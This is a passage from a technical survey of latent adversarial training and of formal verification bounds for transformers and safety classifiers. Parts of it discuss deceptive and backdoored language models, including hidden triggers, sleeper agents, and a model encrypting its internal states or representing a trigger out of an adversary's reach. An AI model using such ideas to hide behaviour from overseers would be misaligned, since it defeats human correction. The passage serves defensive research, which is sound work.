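In the RSA-2048 example, some activation inside the model might record whether the factors have appeared. The Surgeon could switch it on directly, without knowing the factors. If the model then misbehaved, the developer would have found the failure during training.

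The essay calls this a form of relaxed adversarial training, but the method implements only part of Hubinger's scheme. The Surgeon has no overseer and doesn't estimate P(A), the chance that the situation will arise. Limits on the Surgeon's changes replace that estimate, though a small change isn't necessarily a likely one.

Without limits, the Surgeon can always make the model fail, most easily by changing activations near the output, as in the earlier example of the forbidden token. The essay suggests keeping it out of the last few layers, capping the size of each change, and limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. Limits that are too loose are at least easy to notice, because the model keeps failing however long it trains.

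It is harder to notice when the limits on the Surgeon are too tight. One commenter supposed that the activation recording the factors is very large when they are present and very small otherwise. A Surgeon restricted to small changes couldn't switch this activation between the two directly. It would have to find many small changes to earlier activations that together produce a large one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones.

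Another commenter asked whether the training might just teach the model to encrypt its internal states, and the author agreed there would be some pressure in that direction. The author also accepts in the essay that the method can't fix a model that is already robustly deceptive, so training would have to start before the model reaches that point.

### The training procedure

Researchers had used latent adversarial training (LAT) to make image classifiers more robust to small pixel changes. In 2024, Casper and colleagues applied it to failures that the developer can't identify in advance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues then developed a version for language models that targets particular kinds of bad behaviour (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024).

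Both divide the model into early layers, which turn an input x into activations h, and late layers, which turn h into an output. The adversary adds a list of numbers, δ, to h. In a language model, h comes from the residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them.

The length of δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, must not exceed a limit ε. A limit of 3 allows a change of 3 in one activation or 0.3 in each of 100. The untargeted version of the training problem is

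minimise over the weights: the average over examples of max L(late(h + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ of length at most ε

Here y is the desired output and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

In the targeted version, the adversary also has an example of a bad output to aim for. For harmful requests, each training example consists of a request, a refusal and a harmful reply. The procedure of Sheshadri and colleagues goes as follows:

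1. Run the request through the early layers to get h, and choose a starting δ within the limit.
2. Compute the attack loss, −log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal)), with δ added to h.
3. Move δ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply)).
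5. Train on harmless requests without any δ, so that the model keeps answering them as before.

The untargeted adversary instead takes steps that raise −log P(refusal), making refusal less likely without steering the model toward a particular reply.

Several details of these attacks came from trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, than by attacking one. They changed activations only at the request's tokens, not the reply's. Casper and colleagues also clipped each changed activation to the range of the unchanged activations in the same batch, to make the attack less likely to reach irrelevant states.

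Neither team expects an attacker to access the internals of a deployed model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every internal state, and they think this is why the method has potential. The adversary can search states that the developer doesn't know how to produce, so it may find failures that the developer missed.

### Missed and spurious failures in a small network

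The two-input network from the section on bounds shows how such a search can go wrong. Its output is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a true maximum of 2 when both inputs are restricted to between −1 and 1.

The first attack follows the gradient on the inputs, starting from (−1, 0). Both ReLUs receive −1, so they are off and stay off under any small change to the input. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attack returns a maximum of 0. The same happens from any starting point where both ReLUs are off, which is a quarter of all inputs. From almost anywhere else, the attack reaches 2. Restarting from random points would soon find that maximum here, but nobody knows how many restarts would be enough in a large model.

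Now let the adversary change the hidden values h₁ and h₂ directly. The input (0.5, 0) produces hidden values (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1. Since f = h₁ + h₂, the gradient with respect to the hidden values is never zero, so the search can't get stuck. If the adversary can change each value by up to r, it can always reach an output of 1 + 2r.

| Allowed change r | Highest output found | Comparison with the true maximum of 2 |
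|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | Too low, so the search can miss a real failure |
| 0.5 | 2 | Correct |
| 1 | 3 | Too high, because no input produces hidden values of (1.5, 1.5) |
| 1.5 | 4 | Too high, but the box contains every reachable pair of hidden values |

The search at r = 0.4 would miss a failure defined as an output above 1.9, and the search at r = 1 would find a spurious failure if the threshold were 2.5.

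The reachable pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A box around (0.5, 0.5) meets the coverage condition only if it contains the whole triangle, which requires r to be at least 1.5. At r = 1.5, the maximum over the box is 4, the same as the interval bound.

The correct answer at r = 0.5 is a coincidence. If the score were h₁ − h₂, its true maximum would also be 2, but its maximum within the box would be only 1. A radius that is right for one kind of failure may therefore be too small for another.

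A network can also become harder to attack without changing its behaviour. Doubling the weights of both hidden units and halving the weights after them leaves the network's function unchanged. But the input (0.5, 0) now produces hidden values of (1, 1), and the adversary can raise the output only to 1 + r. At r = 0.4, the highest output it can reach falls from 1.8 to 1.4. One remedy is to measure the adversary's changes relative to how much each activation normally varies. Casper and colleagues tried such a measure and found no clear difference in their results, so this may not have been a serious problem for the models they tested.

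The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* compares attacks on activations to the safety factor in construction, where engineers might design a building to withstand five times its maximum expected load. A model that behaves well under activation changes that no input could cause may likewise have some margin against changes that inputs can cause. But engineers can estimate the maximum load, whereas nobody knows how far a dangerous prompt could move a language model's activations, or in which direction, so it's unclear whether a given ε provides any margin.

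### First tests on unfamiliar failures

Casper and colleagues compared training models under attacks on their inputs, attacks on their activations, and random changes to their activations. They planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, then trained the models on clean data and checked whether the trojans remained. They also tested the models on types of attack not used in training.

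The experiments with an image classifier used eight trojans and 18 unfamiliar types of attack. Attacking activations gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness throughout. On a combined measure of the two, the improvement was 68% greater than with input attacks, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. For trojans triggered by natural features in the image, it was 1.5% greater. With a classifier for text about injuries, the advantages were about 1%.

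In some configurations, LAT made a language model more susceptible to its trojan. Training with attacks on the inputs sometimes had the same effect. Since the training never used the trigger, a developer who didn't know about the trojan would have no direct way to notice that it had become stronger.

### Harmful requests, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. In the experiments on harmful requests, they compared it with refusal training alone and with R2D2, a method that repeatedly searches during training for text that makes the model fail. They tried six kinds of attack, from plain requests to automated searches, and used another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded.

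The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row shows refusal training combined with attacks on the numerical representations of the input tokens and attacks on deeper activations.

| Training | Success rate of the best attack | Average over six attacks | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 19.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
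| Refusal training | 14.3% | 6.0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal training with both kinds of attack | 6.8% | 1.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

The full method made the model much more robust but lowered its MMLU score by about 2.5 points. It needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2, which was run only on Llama-2-7B-chat, needed more than 6,500 times as much. R2D2 also gave worse results on most measures.

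These results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of attack. When the researchers trained Llama 2 against token-representation attacks alone, no test attack succeeded more than 4.3% of the time, which left little room for the deeper attacks to help. On Llama 3, untargeted LAT gave comparable or slightly worse protection than targeted LAT against most attacks, but much worse protection against two of them.

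The success rates also depend on which model judges the attacks. A second judge counted considerably more attacks as successful, though the comparison between methods came out much the same. Under either judge, the trained Llama 3 model still failed on some prompts, and the researchers found more such prompts by hand. The experiment shows a large reduction in the failure rate under known attacks, which is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

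The backdoor experiments used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues pretended not to know the phrase and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) with and without LAT. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two replies. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

In one case, the average score with the phrase present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In the least successful case, DPO with LAT raised it from −4.6 to about 0, while DPO alone left it at −4.3. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than a point when the researchers trained without a guess at the phrase.

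The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues supports the conclusion that LAT can remove backdoors deliberately trained on a fixed phrase, using an adversary that doesn't know the trigger but has examples of the general kind of harmful answer to aim for. They suggest more broadly that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. But a model that had learned to hide its intentions might represent its trigger in a way that small changes to the activations can't reach.

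The remaining experiments were attempts to remove knowledge from models. In one, the adversary pushed the model to recall the text of the Harry Potter books while training pushed it to forget. When questioned in Spanish or given summaries, the model showed less familiarity with the books than a model trained with the same unlearning method without LAT. With summaries, the original model scored 0.575 for familiarity, compared with 0.116 after unlearning without LAT and 0.039 after unlearning with it. MMLU fell by 1.7 points.

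Another experiment tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from a model. The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to chance. The researchers then retrained both unlearned models on two examples from the material targeted for unlearning, for at most 20 steps. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

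Across all their tests of this kind, retraining closed about 75% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning didn't use LAT, and about 60% when it did. So LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind bad behaviour. They also found that LAT was difficult to tune and that its results depended on the data, the layers and ε.

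### Later versions

Later work has tried to produce the adversary's changes with less computation, make them more varied, or rely less on harmful examples. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these methods. ReFAT (2025) adds a steering vector to the activations for a harmful request instead of running a search for each request. The vector is the average activations for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. Adding it tends to stop the model from refusing, so training can teach the model to refuse anyway. Deep-Refusal (2025) removes the direction associated with refusal at randomly chosen layers and tokens.

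Chen and colleagues argue that these methods and targeted LAT cover too narrow a range of failures. At each step, the adversary finds one change to the internal states that would produce a fixed reply or remove refusal, and the model mostly learns to resist direct compliance. Real attacks can lead to other kinds of harmful answers, such as ones inside a story or code.

Their adversary searches for several changes at once and has no target reply. Each change is a vector of fixed length, added at every token in an early layer. The method measures the average shift each change causes in a later layer's activations over a batch of harmful requests. For K changes, the average shifts c₁ to c_K form the columns of a matrix, and the adversary maximises its nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

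Maximizing the nuclear norm favors shifts that are both large and different from each other. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two at right angles have a nuclear norm of 2. Because the shifts are averaged over requests, movements in opposite directions cancel out, so the adversary searches for changes that have a consistent effect on many requests. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under all these changes, and to answer harmless requests as the original model did.

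To check whether this produces more varied failures, Chen and colleagues group the resulting replies by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if every reply means the same thing and log 4, or about 1.39, if the replies fall evenly into four groups. They report much higher entropy than with earlier adversaries, and better resistance to attacks in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

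This addresses a weakness, but the objective doesn't measure harm. It rewards large shifts in the later layer, some of which may only produce nonsense. The search also covers only as many directions as there are vectors, so finding more varied failures doesn't show that it has found every important kind.

Other researchers have made LAT more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines it with a technique that trains small corrections to a model's activations while leaving most of its weights unchanged. The corrections worked best when applied to a stretch of tokens at the end of the text, and not in very late layers.

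*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces harmful requests in the training data with fewer than 100 statements about personality traits, less than a thousandth as many examples as earlier LAT methods used. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the same kind of training, in which the adversary changes the model's activations to make it agree with an undesirable statement about itself, and the model is trained to keep giving the desirable answer. *Latent Personality Alignment* reports that the robustness carries over to harmful requests and to different types of attack. If that holds more widely, developers could train against some harms without listing them first, but they would still have to test for each harm separately because the training objective does not include any of them.

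## Computing sound bounds for transformers

Gradient attacks on internal states work on language models with seven or eight billion parameters, because an attack only has to run the model forwards and backwards. A sound bound has to enclose every nonlinear step between the perturbed state and the output, which is why even the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were hard to verify.

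Current language models are transformers. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, so the ReLU is its only nonlinear step. A transformer also multiplies and divides input-dependent values by one another, and the triangle relaxation of the ReLU does not bound these operations.

### What one attention head computes

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token to another. To update the token at one position, a head in GPT-2 works as follows:

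1. Normalise each token: subtract the mean of its numbers, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned scale and shift. This is layer normalisation.
2. Multiply the current token by a learned matrix to get its query, and multiply each token it can read by two other matrices to get a key and a value. Each of these has 64 numbers.
3. Compute a score for each token it can read. Multiply the query by that token's key, number by number, add up the products and divide by 8, the square root of 64.
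4. Apply the softmax to the scores, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1.
5. Average the values using these weights, multiply the result by one more matrix and add it to the current token.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a perceptron, a small ordinary network that changes each token separately.

The perceptron is the easiest part to bound. It usually replaces the ReLU with a smooth curve such as GELU, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for bounding such curves. The method takes a line mx with any slope m and shifts it up by the largest value of f(x) − mx between l and u, so that the line never falls below the curve f on that interval. For GELU between −1 and 1, a slope of 0.5 encloses the curve between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.34. Every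 slope gives a sound line, so a verifier can use gradients to search for the best slope, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. Kern and colleagues report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

### Multiplying queries by keys

Suppose an entry q of a query vector and an entry k of a key vector both lie between −1 and 1. The plane q − k + 1 is a sound upper bound on their product. It is exact at three of the four corners of the square, but at q = 1 and k = −1 the plane equals 3 and the product is −1. A second upper bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner and 4 too high at q = −1 and k = 1.

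At every point, the lower of the two planes is at most 1 above the product. But which plane is lower varies from point to point, and bound propagation needs a single plane. Following both planes doubles the number of cases for each product, and a head that compares 20 tokens with one another, using 64 numbers for each token, computes 25,600 products.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by expressing the fold with a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so a verifier can relax the fold with the methods it already has for ReLUs, either by a fixed rule or by searching for the best slope. The researchers tested this on 1,400 problems from ten models that classify text as positive or negative. On most of them, the bounds were clearly tighter than those of the leading earlier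 method but took longer to compute.

### The best bound from score intervals

Adding the bounds on the products gives an interval for each score. The verifier must then find how large the weighted average of the values can be when the scores lie in those intervals.

If three tokens have values 3, 1 and 0, and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 4, then each attention weight is at most 4/6. Bounding the weights separately therefore limits the weighted average of the values to 3 × 4/6 + 1 × 4/6, or about 2.67. The average can't reach this bound, because the first two weights would have to add up to more than 1.

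*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly. Raising one token's score while the others stay fixed always moves the average towards that token's value, so the average reaches its maximum at some choice with every score at one end of its interval. If the tokens are sorted by value, the best choice puts the scores of the top *k* at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends, so only four of the eight choices for three tokens need checking. The averages for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1.33, 2.17, 1.78 and 1.33, so the maximum is 2.17. For 512 tokens, there are 513 choices to check instead of about 10¹⁵⁴.

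The researchers added this step to CROWN and tested it on small digit classifiers that cut each image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The percentages cover only images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Digits | Tokens | Largest pixel change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
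| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

When the model classifies only two digits, the exact softmax step certifies most of the images that CROWN misses at a radius of 0.03. With ten digits, the correct label's score has to exceed nine others, and almost no images are certified at the same radius. Some of the uncertified images may actually be misclassified somewhere within that radius, so loose bounds may not explain all of the shortfall.

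The gains were smaller when a perceptron followed the attention. On pictures of clothing, at a pixel change of 0.02, the share of all test images certified rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The classifier labelled 70.8% of the unchanged images correctly. For these models, the verifier used the better of CROWN's bound and the new one for each wrong label.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound using only the values and the score intervals. This limit resembles the convex relaxation barrier for ReLUs, and getting past it again requires keeping relations that separate intervals discard. Suppose a head reads two tokens. The first has score x and value 2 − x, where x is an input between −1 and 1, so raising its score lowers its value. The second has score 0 and value 0. The true maximum of the output is 1, at x = 0. Separate intervals allow the first token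 to have a score of 1 and a value of 3 at the same time, which gives a bound of 2.19.

### How hard one head is to certify

In the single-author preprint *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that attention is hard to verify because it multiplies a varying query by varying keys. Verification researchers have often blamed the softmax instead.

If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute. The head's output is a weighted average, so it exceeds a number λ exactly when

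Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0

where sⱼ is the score of token j and hⱼ is its value in the direction of interest. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so a program can maximise the terms separately and add up the results. The worst case is the λ at which this total is zero. In the three-token example, λ = 2.17 gives terms of about 3.33, −1.17 and −2.17, which cancel. The method also handles the two-token example correctly, because it maximises over x itself and never separates the score from the value.

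Lists of permitted words are also manageable, however many sentences they allow. If each word has five choices, the program only has to solve five fixed-query problems, one for each candidate for the query's word.

When the query and a key can both vary, each within a box, the problem becomes NP-hard even for two tokens. Ataei proves this using the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. The corners of the boxes encode the possible divisions, and the score between the two tokens is largest at the best division. Even approximation can be hard, because unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every head whose score varies by between 1.12 and 2.

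These results still allow good bounds when the changes are small. The error from using separate intervals is proportional to the radius of the perturbation set. In the two-token example, the true maximum stays at 1, while the interval bound is about 1.10 if x varies by at most 0.1 and about 1.01 if x varies by at most 0.01. The output of a typical head also changes in proportion to the radius, so the error remains a fixed share of that change however small the radius gets.

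Ataei constructs a certificate whose error shrinks with the square of the radius. Like the semidefinite relaxation described earlier, it keeps a table of products, including each attention weight multiplied by the change in its token, so the relaxation can't freely combine a high weight with a high value. For the exponential in the softmax, it uses the same curve-and-line enclosure as Qin and colleagues. This enclosure's error shrinks with the square of the interval's width.

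### Tests on the heads of GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of about 20 tokens. Each test allowed every token the head reads, including the one that supplies the query, to move by a small fraction of its length. The gap in the table is the distance between the bound and the highest output a search found, as a percentage of the output's range. The figures are medians for heads reading the first five tokens of each prompt.

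| Change to each token | Intervals | CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

In a larger set of tests that also included heads with 9 and 13 input tokens, the median gap was 21% for changes of 2%. Because a search may miss the true maximum, the real gaps could be somewhat smaller. With the query fixed, the bounds could be compared with the exact worst case, and the median gap was 0.4% for changes of 0.2% and 4.8% for changes of 2%. The new bounds were tighter than CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

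The new certificate is more accurate than CROWN but much slower. CROWN took one or two hundredths of a second per head. With a varying query, the new certificate took a median of 22 seconds per head for five tokens, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen. At 382 seconds per head, checking all 144 heads on one prompt would take about 15 hours on the same four processor threads.

These perturbations are tiny compared with a change of wording. Two unrelated vectors of equal length differ by about 140% of that length, so replacing a word could move a token a hundred times further than the 1% in the table. The bounds loosen quickly because attention is sensitive. At a 1% perturbation, the least certain attention weight in a typical head has an upper bound about 14 times its lower bound.

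Numerical error can also make the semidefinite solver's output invalid as an upper bound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in an early run on artificial heads, the solver returned a value below a score that a real input achieved. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output only as a set of dual multipliers, as in the dual bounds described earlier, and computes a sound bound from them with an allowance for rounding.

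Each of these certificates covers a single head, from its layer-normalised input tokens to its output. A head has about 197,000 weights, less than 0.2% of GPT-2 small. Even tight certificates for all 144 heads don't combine into one for the whole model, because each head's output changes the input to every later head.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides one quantity by another, and both depend on the same numbers. For example, a token might have only two numbers, a between 1 and 5 and b between −1 and 0. Subtracting the mean turns a into (a − b)/2, which is also the standard deviation, so a always normalises to exactly 1. A method that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.5 to 3 for each, and therefore a range of 1/6 to 6 for the result.

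A second loss comes from treating the coordinates separately. Ataei calculates it for the variance. Suppose the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 token can change by any amounts whose squares add up to at most ρ². The change in variance is then a linear term plus a quadratic term, and the quadratic term is at most ρ²/768 because the limit ρ² applies to all the coordinates together.

A coordinate-by-coordinate method ignores the fact that the coordinates share one budget. Any one coordinate could use nearly all of it, so the method has to allow nearly ρ² for every coordinate at once. After subtracting the mean, the exact allowance is 767ρ²/768 per coordinate, so the average over the 768 coordinates is also 767ρ²/768, which is 767 times the true maximum.

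The factor of 767 applies only to that squared part of the variance, not to the whole bound on the model. For very small changes, the squared part hardly matters. But better slopes can't remove the loss, because every method that relaxes one operation at a time incurs it. A relaxation that treats the sum of squares as one operation avoids it.

To see how much such losses matter in a trained model, Ataei isolated the part of complete GPT-2 layers' response that isn't proportional to the change in the input. The theory predicted that bounds on this part would be too large by a median factor of about 140. CROWN's bounds were even looser, but their looseness closely followed the prediction across layers and heads.

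### How errors build up with depth

Every layer takes the previous layer's bounds as input, so slack in one layer's bounds loosens the next layer's. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) incidentally measured this effect in ordinary ReLU networks. To save memory, they replaced some of CROWN's bounds on hidden units with interval bounds. In digit classifiers with two layers, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they changed by about 4 to 6, and with six by about 750 to 790. All the bounds were still sound.

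Attention can make the bounds widen faster. If a query entry and a key entry both lie within r of zero, their product lies within r² of zero, so doubling r quadruples the range this product contributes to the attention score. The softmax limits the growth because a weighted average stays within the range of the values. But the bounds on the values have widened too, and the head adds its output to a token representation that was already uncertain.

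The easy case of a fixed query also applies only in the first layer. If only the first few words of a prompt can change, the last token's query is fixed there. By the second layer, the token's vector includes information from the changed words, so its query varies too. The method for lists of permitted words has the same limitation, since after one layer a token's vector depends on all the words it can attend to.

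*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to preserve more of these relations from layer to layer by describing each token's possible values with polynomials instead of a box. Polynomials can represent the products of queries and keys exactly in BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model that normalises its tokens after attention. GPT-2 normalises them before attention, which adds an error term. Bounds over a ball of radius 0.002 were too loose to distinguish two heads in BERT-tiny's first layer, but bounds over a set built from paraphrases were tight enough to do so.

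Memory is a separate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to run CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. Splitting only the storage of the weights saved less memory but left the bounds unchanged. Adding GPUs can make room for larger models, but it doesn't tighten the relaxation.

### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

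Another approach is to build a transformer whose sensitivity is limited from the start. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for any two inputs,

size of f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≤ K × size of x₁ − x₂

The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. Once K is known, certification takes almost no computation, because an input change of size r can change the output by at most Kr. This bound holds around every input, so a verifier doesn't need to propagate bounds through the network for each new prompt.

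For a matrix, the Lipschitz bound K is the most it can stretch any vector. For a chain of steps, multiplying the K of each step gives a valid K for the whole chain. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, so even a block with K = 1 can double the bound. GPT-2 small has 24 of these additions, and doubling at each one would give a bound of about 17 million. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs.

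In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture to deal with this. They removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores and replaced each addition with a weighted average, which keeps K at 1 if the block's own K is 1 and the activations stay small. After every training step they also limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector.

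This worked well on a small scale. A transformer with about two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, kept its bound below 2 and predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. Its loss was lower than that of a standard model, though that model may have been poorly tuned. The results for 145 million parameters and ordinary internet text were much worse:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
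|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Constrained just enough to match ordinary training | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its bound is useless as a certificate because it guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by no more than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number in standard single-precision arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

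The true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, so it doesn't seem to operate near its theoretical worst case. The bound multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, even though one input rarely causes all of them. Interval bounds have the same weakness. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a different architecture, or something other than a single global bound, might do better.

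Even a bound of 10 is of little use when the wording changes. These models cap the root mean square of each token's initial vector at 1. Two unrelated vectors at that cap are about 1.4 apart, so under this bound, swapping one word could change the output scores by as much as 14, with both distances also measured as root mean squares.

### How the sizes compare

The table sets out how far each method has got. Some of the parameter counts come from the models' published designs.

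| Source | Largest transformer | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 verification competition | Image classifiers, up to 76,000 parameters | The whole model, near one image |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One-layer image classifiers, about 8,000 weights in the layer | The whole model, near one image |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, about 14.5 million parameters in its smaller published version | The whole model, with small changes to chosen words' vectors |
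| Ataei | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters | One head at a time |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 145 million parameters | The whole model, but with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ at ordinary accuracy |

Lipschitz methods have apparently scaled further outside language modelling. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a paper on a design called LipNeXt. According to that paper's title, the design gives certified robustness for models with up to a billion parameters.

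Developers of the leading closed language models generally don't publish how large the models are. But Newhouse and colleagues mention a training method that Moonshot AI used in 2025 on a model with a trillion parameters. That model is about 70,000 times the size of TinyBERT and 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small, whose attention heads Ataei could certify only one at a time.

The competition results showed that parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, and they may understate it here. TinyBERT's smaller version has four layers, while large language models usually have dozens, and errors tend to multiply with depth. Large language models also take much longer inputs than the 13 tokens in Ataei's slowest tests. A simpler certificate from the same work can handle a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals are known, but its error is proportional to the radius rather than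 to the radius squared.

### Generating one token after another

The classifiers in these experiments produce their output in a single forward pass, whereas a language model needs a new forward pass for every token it generates.

Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score, and a verifier must determine what the model will write for every prompt in X. If the verifier can prove that the same token scores highest for every prompt, it can add that token to the text and continue. The proof requires a separate margin against every other token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, there are 99,999 margins at each step, compared with nine for the digit classifier that was already almost impossible to certify at 0.03.

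If the verifier can't rule out a second token, it has to follow both continuations. Two possibilities at each of 100 steps make about 10³⁰ texts. A loose bound can fail to rule out a token that the model would never choose, which makes the verifier follow texts that the model would never write. When the model samples its tokens at random, every token is possible at every step, so even a perfect bound on the scores wouldn't reduce the choice to one.

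The verifier could instead put all the likely next tokens into one convex set and continue with a single calculation. But the vectors of different words are far apart, so the set would be much wider than a 1% change, and at 1% CROWN's bound on a single head was already off by twice the head's whole range. The uncertainty in the original prompt also remains, because the model uses the prompt's keys and values again for every new token.

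## Guarantees obtained so far about harmful output from language models

Researchers have so far obtained only narrow guarantees, such as ones about the last layer of a filter, the responses to a single prompt, or prompts that differ from a given one by a few characters. No verifier can yet bound what a large language model will write across a useful set of prompts.

### Boxes around harmful examples in a safety classifier

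Many developers run a guardrail classifier alongside their language model to block prompts or responses that it scores as harmful. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three such classifiers, which they had trained from BERT (an early language model from Google), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

In each classifier, a transformer turns a text into a list of numbers, x, and a final layer turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

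score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c)

The w's and c are fixed, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which increases from 0 to 1. The classifier flags a text whose score is above a threshold. The claim to verify is that the score is above the threshold for every x in some region that represents harmful text.

To build the region, Kezins and colleagues collected the x produced by each of 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They then rotated the axes to line up with the directions in which these points vary most, and drew the smallest box around the points. In a second version, they first sorted the points into clusters, then drew a box around each.

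The lowest score in a box is easy to compute. The sigmoid is increasing, so the score is lowest where the weighted sum is lowest, and an interval bound gives the exact minimum of that sum. The check needs only one multiplication per entry of x, even for a model with eight billion parameters, because all the operations that make a transformer hard to bound come before x.

The drawback is that the claim covers lists of numbers rather than texts. Suppose x has two entries, the classifier flags a text when x₁ + x₂ is above 3, and two harmful texts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), so the classifier catches both. A box drawn around these points along the original axes also contains (1, 1), which the classifier misses, though perhaps no text produces it. Rotating the axes fixes this example because the box shrinks to the line between the two points, where the sum is always 4. But with hundreds or thousands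 of entries, even a rotated box is mostly empty space, and every entry is at an extreme in its worst corner.

Every box configuration that Kezins and colleagues tried contained a point below the threshold, for all three classifiers. They cannot turn such a point back into text, so the point itself is no evidence that a real prompt would get through. The better evidence comes from the examples they used to build the boxes, some of which score far below the threshold:

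| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 |
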